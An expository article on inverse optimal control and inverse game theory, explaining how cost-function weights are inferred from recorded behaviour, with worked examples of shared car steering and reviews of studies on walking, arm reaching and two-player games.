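# Inferring Human Goals with Inverse Optimal Control and Inverse Game Theory

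## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for estimating what a person or machine was trying to achieve from a record of how it behaved. It reverses the older problem of optimal control, which is to compute the actions that best serve a stated objective, by starting with the actions and finding the objective they best serve. Inverse noncooperative game theory extends this approach to several decision-makers who act on one system, each with its own objective. Researchers have applied these methods to drivers, pilots and machine operators, to arm and eye movements, and to the flight of insects.

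A machine that shares control with a person may need to infer that person's goal. Suppose a driver and a steering assistant both turn one wheel, and the car responds to the sum of what they apply. If the driver moves left in the lane to give a cyclist room while the assistant tries to hold the centre, the assistant steers right, the driver pushes harder to the left, and their efforts cancel. An assistant with a good estimate of the driver's goal could help with the manoeuvre, or at least stay out of its way. Engineers cannot simply fix the assistant's objective in advance, because the right objective depends on the driver's, as *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) points out in modelling shared control as a game. Asking drivers for a formula would not help much either. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example of a task whose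 competing demands are hard to weigh explicitly. The assistant can, however, use the driver's behaviour at the wheel as evidence of the goal.

### Describing the car and the driver

The state of the car is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future motion. It includes the car's sideways offset in the lane, its heading and its speed. An input is whatever the driver or the assistant applies to the car, here a torque on the steering wheel. The dynamics are the equation that gives how fast the state changes for each combination of state and input.

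The driver enters the model through a cost function, the quantity that the model takes the driver to minimise over time. A modeller builds it from basis functions, which are ingredients such as the squared offset and the squared steering torque, and attaches to each a cost weight, a number that says how much that ingredient counts against the others. Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024), in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*, write the total as

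∫ cᵀφ(t, x(t), u(t)) dt,

where x is the state, u the input, φ the list of basis functions and c the list of weights. The modeller chooses φ, and the weights in c are the unknowns. Doubling every weight doubles the cost of every possible drive and leaves the cheapest drive the cheapest, so behaviour can reveal weights only relative to one another. Islam and colleagues therefore treat one weight as known.

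### Solving the forward problem once

The smallest useful version has one state and one input. Let x be the car's offset in metres from the middle of the road, and let u be the sideways speed, in metres per second, that the steering produces. The dynamics are

dx/dt = ax + u.

The number a describes how the car moves when nobody steers. On a crowned road, highest in the middle, a car that is off the middle drifts further out, and a is positive. On a dished road it rolls back, and a is negative. The driver's cost is

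J = ∫ (q x² + r u²) dt

over an unlimited future, with q the weight on offset and r the weight on steering effort.

When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, as here, the best input is a fixed multiple of the state, u = −kx. The number k is the feedback gain. With a gain of 2 per second, a driver who is half a metre off the middle steers back at one metre per second. Substituting u = −kx into the dynamics gives dx/dt = (a − k)x, so an initial offset x₀ shrinks as x₀e^((a−k)t), provided that k is larger than a. The integral then has a closed form:

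J(k) = x₀² (q + r k²) / (2(k − a)).

A higher gain removes the offset sooner and costs more effort. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 2rk(k − a) = q + rk², which rearranges to

q/r = k² − 2ak.

Solving for the gain gives k = a + √(a² + q/r). On a crowned road with a = 0.5, a driver whose ratio q/r is 2 steers with a gain of 2. A passenger who knows a and measures k can use the same equation to compute q/r.

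### The costate and the minimum principle

Larger systems rarely allow such a shortcut. The general tool is Pontryagin's minimum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory has to satisfy. It introduces one new variable for each state, the costate p(t), which acts as a price: it measures how fast the cost still to come would rise if something nudged the state upwards at time t. The costate goes into an expression called the Hamiltonian,

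H = q x² + r u² + p(ax + u),

which adds the cost accruing at this moment to the priced change in the state. The principle then requires two things of the driver's trajectory:

∂H/∂u = 2ru + p = 0

dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −2qx − ap.

Under the first condition, the added effort of steering slightly more equals the later penalties it avoids. The second relates the costate at one moment to its value at the next, through the penalty on the current offset and the tendency of the dynamics to enlarge or shrink that offset. In the one-state problem, the costate is p = 2rkx. Substituting this into the first condition gives u = −kx, and substituting it into the second gives q/r = k² − 2ak.

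For a general problem, Islam and colleagues replace the two squared terms with cᵀφ and ax + u with the full dynamics. The weights and the costate still enter both conditions linearly. An analyst can therefore insert a recorded x and u and solve for the weights and the costate, without first computing the best drive for every candidate set of weights. Several of the estimation methods use this approach.

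### Two agents on one wheel

Once the assistant is switched on, the dynamics become dx/dt = ax + u_D + u_A, where u_D is the driver's input and u_A is the assistant's. The driver and the assistant each have their own cost function, and the best input for each depends on the other's, so "optimal" no longer has a plain meaning. *Inverse Optimal Control and Inverse Noncooperative Dynamic Game Theory* (Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues, 2022) credits Starr and Ho, who extended such games to any number of players in 1969, with first noting explicitly that it was no longer obvious what should count as a solution.

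The usual answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, write the condition for agent i as

J_i(F_i\*, F_−i\*) ≤ J_i(F_i, F_−i\*)

for every alternative gain F_i that keeps the system stable, where F_−i\* stands for the equilibrium gains of all the others. The word "noncooperative" means only that each agent minimises its own cost. The costs may conflict, and they may also largely agree.

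The one-state car makes the consequence easy to compute. If the assistant steers by u_A = −k_A x, the driver in effect faces a road with a − k_A in place of a, and the earlier formula becomes

q_D/r_D = k_D² − 2(a − k_A)k_D.

The assistant's condition is the same with the labels swapped. If a is again 0.5 and both agents have a ratio of 2, each steers with a gain of 1 at equilibrium. The driver steered with a gain of 2 when alone, and the driver's cost function has not changed. An observer who overlooked the assistant and applied the single-agent formula would compute 1² − 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0 and conclude that the driver did not mind being off the middle at all.

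*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) includes a limiting case for inferring goals from behaviour. Its model driver minimises steering effort plus deviation from a path the driver has chosen, while a pair of coefficients divides authority over the car between driver and automation. When the driver's share is zero, steering cannot reduce the deviation, so the optimal choice is to relax and not steer. An observer therefore cannot infer from the lack of steering where the driver would like to go.

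Agents can also differ in the kind of strategy they follow. An open-loop strategy is an input plan fixed in advance as a function of time; a feedback strategy is a rule that reacts to the current state. For a single driver with exact dynamics and no disturbances, the best plan and the best rule produce the same drive. In a game they generally do not. Under feedback strategies, a driver who lets the car drift can count on the assistant to respond to the drift. Under open-loop strategies the assistant's plan stays as it is whatever the car does, so the driver has more reason to correct. For the one-state car, the minimum principle gives the open-loop condition

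q_D/r_D = k_D(k_D + k_A − 2a),

where the gains now describe how the inputs move with the offset along the planned path. Two agents with a ratio of 2 would each correct with a gain of about 1.28 instead of 1. The difference carries over to inference. If both agents correct with a gain of 1, the feedback reading puts the driver's ratio at 2 and the open-loop reading puts it at 1, so the estimate shifts by a factor of two on an assumption about whether the driver expects the assistant to react.

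### The inverse problem

For one person, the inverse problem is to find the cost weights under which the recorded behaviour is optimal, given the dynamics, a choice of basis functions and a record of states and inputs. For several agents, it is to find weights for each agent under which their joint behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. Kumar and Reddy seek the solution set, meaning all the cost functions that meet this condition, because more than one usually does.

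The analyst takes the dynamics as known, so an error in them leads to an error about the person's goal. A driver who steers with a gain of 2 has a ratio of 2 on the crowned road with a = 0.5 and a ratio of 6 on a dished road with a = −0.5. An analyst who mistook one road for the other would be wrong by a factor of three about how much the driver minds being off the middle. Kumar and Reddy similarly warn that an analyst whose model leaves out a system's physical constraints may mistake the effects of physics for preferences.

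A machine that copies the driver's gain will reproduce the driver's steering on the same road. Estimating a cost function can help predict the steering on a different road. If the car moves from the crowned road to the dished one, the copied gain is still 2, but the inferred ratio of 2 gives a new gain of −0.5 + √(0.25 + 2) = 1, because the dished road helps bring the car back to the centre. The second prediction is better if the driver's weights stay the same and the driver adapts fully to the new road, though both conditions are open to doubt with real people. Even a correct prediction would not establish that the ratio expresses anything the driver wants.

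### What "goal" can refer to

In everyday speech a driver's goal might be a place, a priority or a purpose, and the models treat these very differently.

A target state is a condition the person is trying to reach or hold, such as a position in the lane. In the one-state car, the modeller put the target at x = 0, the middle of the lane. A driver who prefers to sit thirty centimetres to the left has a different target, and a modeller who keeps the target at the middle may conclude from the steady offset that the driver cares little about offsets. In *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, the driver has their own reference path, which is a target that changes along the road.

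The cost weights describe trade-offs. Two drivers can aim for the same line but differ in how much steering effort they will use to stay on it, and q/r measures that difference. Engineers who speak of inferring a goal by inverse optimal control mostly mean inferring these weights.

The model does not include the person's reasons. A driver may steer gently because a child is asleep in the back or because of a sore wrist, and the same low ratio fits both. If the child wakes up, the first driver may well start to steer differently, but the cost function has no term for the child and so cannot predict the change. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* describes the idea that a cost function captures a person's preferences as a widespread assumption in the modelling of human action. Preferences in that sense are the weights that fit the person's behaviour in one task.

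### From Kalman's question to inverse reinforcement learning

The problem was first studied for control systems rather than people. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took an optimal policy and the constraints of a problem as given, looked for the criterion that leads to that policy, and found ways to solve some simple cases. A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, looked for all the cost functions under which a given control law is optimal. He assumed constant linear dynamics, a constant linear control law, a fully measurable state, quadratic costs with constant coefficients and a single input. Molloy and colleagues name Kalman as the first to pose an inverse optimal control problem. That is hard to defend given Bellman and Kalaba's earlier memorandum, though later work took up Kalman's version.

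Kalman found that a control law is often optimal under more than one cost function. Some laws, though, are not optimal under any cost function an engineer would accept, as the one-state car shows. On a crowned road, any gain k above a brings the car back to the middle. But a gain between a and 2a makes k² − 2ak negative, so the law can be optimal only if being off the middle counts as a benefit. A driver who steered this way would keep the car on the road without minimising any sensible mix of offset and effort.

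Researchers soon applied the inverse problem to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) took published linear models of people in tracking tasks, in which an operator works a control to cancel a displayed error, and computed the weights that would make each model optimal. For the simplest case they derived the formula above, with r set to 1 and the sign of a reversed. They had to leave out the operators' reaction delay to fit the theory. Some of the weights were negative, and there was little consistency among them. The data generally covered one subject per condition. Obermayer and Muckler called the results inconclusive. They suspected that quadratic costs might be the wrong form, and that the published models left out some of the variables the operators had responded to. They also complained that experimenters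 asked only vaguely for small errors, which left each subject free to pursue a different objective.

Control theorists spent the following decades mostly on the structure of optimal laws. They came late to the data-based version, which starts from measured trajectories instead of a known law. Molloy and colleagues identify a 2004 paper by Nori and Frezza as among the first, and report almost no work in the leading control journals before 2018. Economists had meanwhile been estimating objectives from decisions, which they called structural estimation. Economics also has early examples of inverse games, including Carraro's 1989 study of the tastes of European central bankers.

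Computer scientists arrived at the same idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem of extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Almost every term they use has a counterpart in inverse optimal control.

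| Optimal control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| input | action |
| dynamics | transition function |
| control law | policy |
| cost function, minimised | reward function, maximised |
| basis functions | features |

Inverse reinforcement learning applies a similar idea in a different setting, usually a Markov decision process, in which time advances in steps and the next state depends partly on chance. Much of the early work assumed a finite number of states. Ng and Russell first characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, as Kalman had done for control laws, and they also found a large set of them. They proposed choosing the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior alternatives.

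Driving soon became a standard example. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2021) describe how one could infer a typical driver's safety and speed preferences when merging from trajectories recorded on motorway entry ramps. Abbeel and Ng modelled the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features, where the features correspond to basis functions and the weights to cost weights. They used the estimated reward function to train a learner, and proved that the learner would perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm might never recover that function.

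## Estimating one person's cost function by inverse optimal control

On a flat road a car neither drifts outwards nor rolls back towards the middle, so the one-state dynamics become dx/dt = u. Suppose a driver steers by u = −2x, so the offset x shrinks as x₀e^(−2t). If an analyst models the driver's cost as ∫ (q x² + u²) dt, the formula for the one-state car gives q = 2² = 4. Such formulas rarely exist for arm movements or realistic cars, so researchers estimate the weights numerically. They can search for weights whose optimal trajectory is close to the recorded one, search for weights under which the recorded trajectory comes closest to satisfying the conditions for optimality, or estimate the weights and the true trajectory together. They can test each method on the flat-road example, where it should recover q = 4.

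### Bilevel search

The most direct method is to guess q, work out how a driver with that weight would steer, and compare the result with the record. On the flat road, such a driver steers with a gain of √q. If q = 1, the predicted offset is x₀e^(−t), which shrinks too slowly, and its squared difference from the recorded offset adds up to about 0.083x₀² over the drive. If q = 9, the predicted offset shrinks too fast, and the total is 0.017x₀². The difference is zero only if q = 4.

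A computer carries out this bilevel method in two nested loops. The inner loop takes the current weights and solves the whole control problem for them. The outer loop measures how far the resulting trajectory lies from the recorded one and chooses the next weights to try. In essence, as Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, set it out, the task is to

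minimise ‖ŷ(θ) − y‖² over θ,

where y is the recorded trajectory, θ the list of weights and ŷ(θ) the trajectory that is optimal under those weights. With several recordings, the analyst adds up the mismatches and looks for one set of weights that serves them all. The comparison can use whatever the analyst has measured. On the flat road it used only offsets, so nobody had to record the steering.

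Testing each guess at the weights requires solving a complete control problem. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, solved about 10,000 such problems to fit the reaching movements of 20 people, and evaluating the mismatch once could take a few minutes. Because numerical solutions are approximate, the mismatch may also change unevenly as the weights change, which makes its slope unreliable. Berret and colleagues therefore used a derivative-free search, which needs only the size of the mismatch at each guess.

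Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, recover the slope by differentiating the optimality conditions. This gives a system of linear equations for how the optimal trajectory changes when each weight changes slightly. The outer loop can then move downhill directly. On five recorded arm movements, the average computing time fell from 100.2 to 26.7 seconds.

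A search may miss the best weights whether or not it uses slopes. On the flat road, the mismatch levels off at 0.25x₀² as q grows, so a search that starts from a very large q has almost no slope to follow. A problem with several weights may also have local minima, where every small change makes the match worse even though a distant set of weights would fit better. To guard against this, Berret and colleagues restarted their search from random weights, and found the results fairly stable.

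### Minimising the optimality residual

A much faster method does without the inner loop. The analyst inserts the record into the two conditions of the minimum principle, which for the flat road are

2u + p = 0

dp/dt = −2qx.

Since u = −2x, the first condition gives the costate as p = −2u = 4x. Its rate of change is 4 dx/dt = 4u = −8x. The second condition then requires −8x = −2qx, so q = 4.

A real record will not satisfy both conditions exactly for any q. The analyst instead minimises the optimality residual, the amount by which the record violates them. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only costates proportional to the offset, p = λx. The record then misses the first condition by (λ − 4)x and the second by 2(q − λ)x. Squaring these, adding them and integrating over the drive gives

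R = (x₀²/4) [(λ − 4)² + 4(q − λ)²].

This function of q and λ is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point at q = λ = 4, and every downhill path leads there. The same is true whenever the cost is linear in its weights, because the weights and the costate then enter both conditions linearly. The sum of squares is therefore a convex quadratic, which a computer can minimise quickly.

The bowl has a single lowest point only because the weight on effort was set to 1. If the analyst leaves that weight free and calls it r, the residual is zero whenever λ = 4r and q = 4r. These solutions include rescaled versions of the same cost function, but also r = q = 0, which describes a driver for whom all drives are equally good. A program that only minimised the residual could return this all-zero answer for any record, even one of random steering. Fixing r at 1 rules out that answer and sets the scale. Molloy,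 Inga and colleagues, in *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, fix the first weight in the list for the same reasons. They note that the choice is arbitrary and that fixing the length of the whole list, treated as a vector, would also work. Fixing a weight at 1 can cause trouble if the person gives that ingredient no weight. Berret and colleagues, who also fixed one weight at 1, advise setting it to zero in that case and fixing another.

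For a general system, Molloy and colleagues minimise

∫ ( ‖∂H/∂u‖² + γ ‖dp/dt + ∂H/∂x‖² ) dt

over the weights and the costate, where γ sets how much a violation of the second condition counts against a violation of the first. The costate is an unknown function of time, which looks like a great deal to estimate. But once the analyst has chosen the weights and the costate's initial value, the best way for the costate to continue follows from a Riccati equation, a standard equation of linear-quadratic control that a computer solves once, backwards in time. The remaining problem is a quadratic in the weights and a few initial values.

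Limits on the input require a different version of the method. A driver who has turned the wheel as far as it will go might steer further if that were possible, so ∂H/∂u need not be zero at that moment. In their second method, Molloy and colleagues check whether ∂H/∂u is zero only at selected times when the input is inside its limits, and require the costate equation to hold exactly at all times.

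Measurement noise is a harder problem. Suppose the steering record is exact, but every measurement of the offset carries a random error whose mean square is a quarter of the offset's own. The analyst takes the costate from the first condition, p = −2u, and uses least squares to choose the q that violates the second condition least. The result is 4/(1 + 1/4) = 3.2, below the true value of 4. Collecting more data does not help, because the calculation squares the errors, so they cannot cancel. A bilevel search would do better on the same data. It compares the measurements with a smooth predicted curve, so the errors fall on both sides of the curve and the estimate approaches 4 with enough repetitions.

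### Estimating the trajectory along with the weights

It is possible to keep this resistance to noise without solving a control problem for every guess. The analyst treats the person's true trajectory as one more unknown, and searches for a trajectory that lies close to the measurements and satisfies the optimality conditions exactly. On the flat road this means choosing x̂, û, p and q to minimise

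∫ (x_measured − x̂)² dt

subject to dx̂/dt = û, 2û + p = 0 and dp/dt = −2q x̂. If the measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with constant spread, the trajectory with the smallest sum of squares is also the one with the highest likelihood, meaning that it makes the measurements most probable. The steering û is one of the unknowns, so the analyst need not have measured it.

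The drawback is that the last constraint multiplies two unknowns, q and x̂, so the problem is no longer convex. In the residual method, x is a recorded number and the product is linear in q. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, note that the problem is nonconvex even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The search can therefore stop at a local optimum, as a bilevel search can.

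The method can also go wrong because the constraints are necessary but not sufficient for optimality. A trajectory that satisfies them could maximise the person's cost, or be a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. Bečanović and colleagues encountered neither in their simulations, but they warn that more complex problems could produce them. They start their search from the solution of one control problem, computed for an initial guess at the weights.

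Likelihood can also describe the person's choice of movement instead of measurement error. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses the maximum-entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to e^(−C), where C is its cost. If the observed movement costs 1 and the only alternative costs 3, the model gives the observed movement a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. The analyst looks for weights that maximize the observed movement's probability.

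A real movement has too many alternatives to list, so the algorithm builds up a small set of them. It solves the control problem for the current weights, adds the resulting trajectory to the set, and computes a change in the weights that would make the observed movement more probable relative to the set. It then solves the control problem again with the new weights. If the result is no closer to the observed movement, in its cost or in its basis functions, the algorithm cuts the change to a quarter and tries again, up to ten times. Without this check, the observed movement might look better than the few alternatives in the set but still be worse than one the algorithm never generated. In simulations of a point moving among obstacles, the method needed two to six rounds.

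### Noise, speed and measurements

The methods have different strengths. The third column is for the version that fits an estimated trajectory to noisy measurements.

| | Bilevel search | Optimality residual | Optimality conditions as constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random measurement errors | tend to average out | can bias the weights | tend to average out |
| Control problems to solve | at least one per guess | none | one at the start, for Bečanović and colleagues |
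| Local optima | possible | none, if the cost is linear in its weights | possible |
| Record of inputs | optional | necessary | optional |

Bečanović and colleagues compared bilevel search with the constrained method on a simulated two-joint arm that moved towards a target for 1.2 seconds. They chose the weights on five basis functions, computed the optimal movement, and added random errors of 0.1° to 10° to the joint angles. The constrained method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for the bilevel search. The error in the recovered trajectory grew roughly in proportion to the noise, and was 2.37° in the middle case.

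At some noise levels, the recovered trajectory was close to the true one even though the recovered weights were far from the true ones. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to overlapping basis functions, because penalising joint velocity and penalising joint jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) have similar effects on the movement. The simulation also favoured both methods, since the same model was used to generate and fit the data.

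Bečanović and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the residual method in its current form on human movement. The method became popular after Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd published a version in 2011, and it works well on exact data from a correctly modelled agent. But in an earlier test on a planar arm, which Bečanović and colleagues cite, errors of only 0.1° led to large errors in both the weights and the trajectory. Peters and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Menner and Zeilinger in which the residual method did worse than the constrained one, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The residual method can also give misleading results when the basis functions are wrong.

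According to Bečanović and colleagues, researchers using this method have rarely put the estimated weights back into the control problem to check whether the resulting movement resembles the person's. A small residual does not guarantee that it will, because the residual measures how nearly the recorded movement satisfies a set of equations, not how far the predicted movement is from the real one.

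### Walking

Inverse optimal control became a common tool for studying human movement through work on walking. Bečanović and colleagues credit Mombaur, Truong and Laumond (2010) with popularising it, both for learning how people walk and for transferring the result to humanoid robots. Mombaur and colleagues model the walker as holonomic, meaning it can move sideways as well as forwards. According to *Towards Assessing the Human Trajectory Planning Horizon*, a researcher can add new candidate objectives to the model and estimate the influence of each. Berret and colleagues later adopted the method's bilevel search to study reaching.

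Other researchers fitted only the shape of the walker's path and left out speed, which let them replace the constrained problem with a convex least-squares one. Such a fit cannot explain why a person slows down before a turn. Even when the fitted weights help a robot choose humanlike routes, this does not show that walkers minimise the same cost.

### Reaching

Berret and colleagues wanted to know whether people minimise a single quantity or a mixture when they reach for something. Earlier researchers had proposed many single cost functions, but several of these predict almost the same path when the target is a point. Berret and colleagues instead used a vertical bar, 2.5 metres high, that participants could touch anywhere, because cost functions that predict similar reaches to a point can predict considerably different landing places on a bar.

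Twenty people sat in front of the bar, looked at it, closed their eyes and touched it in one quick movement. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures, so the group made 2,000 reaches in total. The model treated the arm as two rigid links moving in a vertical plane. The eight candidate components of its cost function included the smoothness of the hand's and joints' movements, the torques at the joints, mechanical energy and neural effort.

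For each person, Berret and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the average fingertip paths from all five postures. The mean error ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm and averaged about 3.6 cm. For 15 of the 20 people, the best cost function was essentially a mixture of mechanical energy and joint acceleration. On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. These shares are more informative than the weights, which depend on the units of the ingredients. The weight on energy was about ten times the weight on acceleration, although the two contributed similar amounts to the total.

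The movements of two participants were unusually variable, and one of them touched points all over the bar. Their fitted cost functions contained no energy term and had errors above 6 cm. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who are not trying to save energy. But errors that large could equally mean that no mixture of the eight ingredients describes these participants well.

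They then fixed the ratio of energy to acceleration at 10 to 1 for everyone and simulated all the reaches again. The mixture matched the fingertip paths better overall than any single component, though it missed the average point of contact by about 8 cm, compared with about 5 cm for joint smoothness alone. From two of the postures, however, joint smoothness alone predicted a path that curved the wrong way, and energy alone exaggerated the curve. The mixture predicted a path between these two, close to the real one.

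Using one ratio for everyone left less room to tailor the model to each person. But the ratio came from the same reaches used to test it, so the result shows that two costs can summarise these movements but not how well they would predict other movements. In a supplementary experiment, two people reached for a horizontal bar instead. The models based on torque and effort again did worse than the mixture, but energy alone also did well, and two participants were too few to clearly distinguish it from the mixture. Berret and colleagues acknowledge that a theory that lets the brain combine any costs could account for almost any movement and might be impossible to refute. They tried to limit this freedom by choosing only costs with a physiological meaning.

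Another study of reaching, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, found less need for a mixture. A composite cost estimated by inverse optimal control predicted the recorded hand positions with an average error of 5.5 cm. The error was 6.2 cm for a purely kinematic cost, which depends on the motion and ignores the forces behind it, and the difference was not statistically significant. An energy cost alone had an error of 15.5 cm. A composite that includes the kinematic cost can fit at least as well as the kinematic cost alone, so a gain of 0.7 cm is weak evidence for the additional terms.

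### Letting the weights change during a movement

All these models assume that a person's priorities stay the same throughout a movement. Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, dropped that assumption for standing long jumps to targets at three distances. They estimated the weights within a short time window, which they slid along the movement. Their aim was to find which objectives affect success and to distinguish jumping styles.

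Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to data from the bar experiment. They wanted robots that work next to people to recognise from the start of a reach where it was going, so that the robots could yield or help sooner. Their data covered 15 people, although Berret and colleagues had tested 20. They extended the maximum-entropy method of Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti to weights that change over time, used seven candidate ingredients of the cost function, and fitted joint velocities as well as joint angles.

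They first estimated separate weights for each person and posture, from three reaches each. The average error in the joint angles was 9.59°, compared with 15.44° for the constant weights of Berret and colleagues. However, the new model had a lot of freedom. It divided each movement into half as many windows as there were samples and allowed seven weights per window, so it had seven adjustable numbers for every two samples, which together contain only four joint angles and four joint velocities. The comparison also favoured the new weights because Berret and colleagues had fitted fingertip paths, while the error was measured in joint angles.

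Mehrdad and colleagues also estimated a single schedule of weights for everybody, using 75 reaches, one for each person and posture. This shared schedule did better than the constant weights estimated from all five postures, even though those were fitted to each person individually. The size of the improvement is uncertain. They report an average error of 11.17° and a reduction of about 27%, but their errors for the five postures average about 12.5°, against 15.7° for the constant weights, a reduction of about 20%. The reported overall figures are identical to those for the fifth posture in the person-by-person fit, so they may have been copied from there by mistake.

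Mehrdad and colleagues scored the shared schedule against all the recorded reaches, most of which they had not used to fit it. The unused reaches were new repetitions by the same people from the same postures, so the test shows that one schedule can describe the whole group, but not how well it would predict a new person or a new starting posture. They leave reaching in three dimensions to future work.

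The 2026 analysis also found a different mix of terms in the cost function. Joint acceleration dominates, especially at the beginning and end of the reach. The rate of change of torque makes a smaller contribution in the middle, and energy matters little. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the earlier emphasis on energy may have been unreliable, because many different mixtures fit about equally badly when errors are as large as 15°.

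Dahmani and colleagues reached a third answer from the same data set. They fitted constant weights to five reaches by one randomly chosen person, one from each posture, and included the hand's distance from the bar among seven ingredients. Distance from the bar had the dominant weight in four of the reaches. In the other, the two versions of the bilevel method gave different weights, which they interpret as a sign of local minima. They report an average joint error of 4.2° for their method and 4.4° for the ordinary bilevel search. The second average is too low to include the reach from the fifth posture, where the errors were 8.7° and 19.9°.

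Errors of around 4° for most of these reaches suggest that constant weights can fit well when they are estimated separately for each movement and the list of candidate cost terms is suitable. The poor fit of the 2011 weights is therefore not enough to show that people's priorities change during a reach. Each of the three analyses picked the best mixture from its own list, using its own measure of error. The lists differ, and the other two did not include distance from the bar. Predicting reaches from a starting posture left out of the fitting might help to choose between the three accounts, but all of them were fitted to every starting posture.

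## Inverse games, when person and machine act on the same system

In the reaching experiments, only one person moved the arm, so the movement was evidence about that person's priorities alone. When an assistant shares the steering, a driver may correct weakly because they don't mind being off center, or because they mind a lot but have learned that the assistant will help.

Suppose the road has a steeper crown than before, so that a = 1. With u₁ for the driver's input and u₂ for the assistant's, the dynamics are

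dx/dt = x + u₁ + u₂.

An analyst records the offset and both inputs, and finds that each agent steers with a gain of 1, so u₁ = u₂ = −x. The offset follows dx/dt = −x and shrinks as x₀e^(−t). The analyst sets the weight on the driver's own effort to 1 and wants to infer q, the weight on the offset.

An analyst who overlooks the assistant will use the single-agent formula and get q = k² − 2ak = 1 − 2 = −1, which describes a driver who benefits from being off the middle. Comparing the assumed dynamics with the recorded motion would reveal that something else is steering. A driver steering alone on this road with a gain of 1 would only cancel the drift, and the car would stay at its initial offset, but the recorded car returned to the middle. An analyst who takes the slope of the road from a map and looks only at the driver's gain will miss this discrepancy.

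### What an inverse game estimates

In Molloy and colleagues' inverse noncooperative game, the analyst knows the dynamics, the basis functions of each agent's cost and any limits on the inputs, and has a record of the state and every agent's inputs. To treat this record as a Nash equilibrium, the analyst must assume that the driver's steering and the assistant's are best responses to each other, a stronger assumption than one person steering alone requires.

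Since behaviour reveals each agent's weights only relative to one another, the estimates cannot show which of the two agents has more at stake.

In *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*, Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024) simulated a noncooperative game in which one player's cost is exactly half the other's, so both players rank all outcomes the same way. The game is noncooperative because the players have no binding agreement. The term can be confusing because engineers also call a person and a machine sharing a steering wheel a cooperative system, as Inga Charaja (2021) does in *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*.

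If the agents did have a binding agreement, their individual goals would be harder to recover. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two players who jointly tilt a beam to control a ball rolling along it. One player put a weight of 20 on the ball's position and 1 on the beam's angle, while the other put 1 on the position and 10 on the angle. When the players minimised the sum of their costs, the method inferred almost identical weights for both, about 10.1 for position and 0.6 for angle. Only the sum affects their behaviour, so an observer cannot tell which player contributed which part.

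Even the sum of the estimated weights was partly wrong. Inga and colleagues write that it resembles the true sum, which holds for the ball's position (20.2 against a true 21) but not for the beam's angle (1.2 against a true 11). Yet the movement computed from the estimated weights stayed within about 1% of the true movement, relative to its peak.

### The open-loop method

Molloy and colleagues assume that each agent follows a plan fixed in advance. The minimum principle then applies to each agent separately. Agent i has its own costate λᵢ and its own Hamiltonian,

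Hᵢ = θᵢᵀgᵢ + λᵢᵀf,

where θᵢ is the list of that agent's weights, gᵢ the list of its basis functions and f the dynamics. The conditions on the input and the costate are the same as for a single agent. The other agents' inputs appear in them only as functions of time, and the analyst has recorded them. The only unknowns in agent i's conditions are therefore its own weights and its own costate.

This splits the game into one residual problem per agent. Each problem has the convex quadratic form that makes single-agent residual methods fast, and the analyst can estimate the driver's weights without estimating the assistant's. A bilevel search, by contrast, has to solve the whole game for every guess, and it may have to search over all the agents' weights at once. The split still works when the states and inputs are limited, as Awasthi (2019) showed in *Forward and Inverse Methods in Optimal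 Control and Dynamic Game Theory*.

For the car, the driver's Hamiltonian is

H₁ = q x² + u₁² + s u₂² + p(x + u₁ + u₂).

The term s u₂² allows for a driver who dislikes the assistant's steering as such, perhaps because the wheel tugs at their hands. If the assistant's input is a fixed plan, nothing the driver does can change that term, and it drops out when the analyst differentiates with respect to u₁ or x. The two conditions are

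2u₁ + p = 0

dp/dt = −2qx − p.

With u₁ = −x, the first equation gives p = 2x. Since dx/dt = −x, the left side of the second equation is −2x and the right side is −2qx − 2x, so q = 0.

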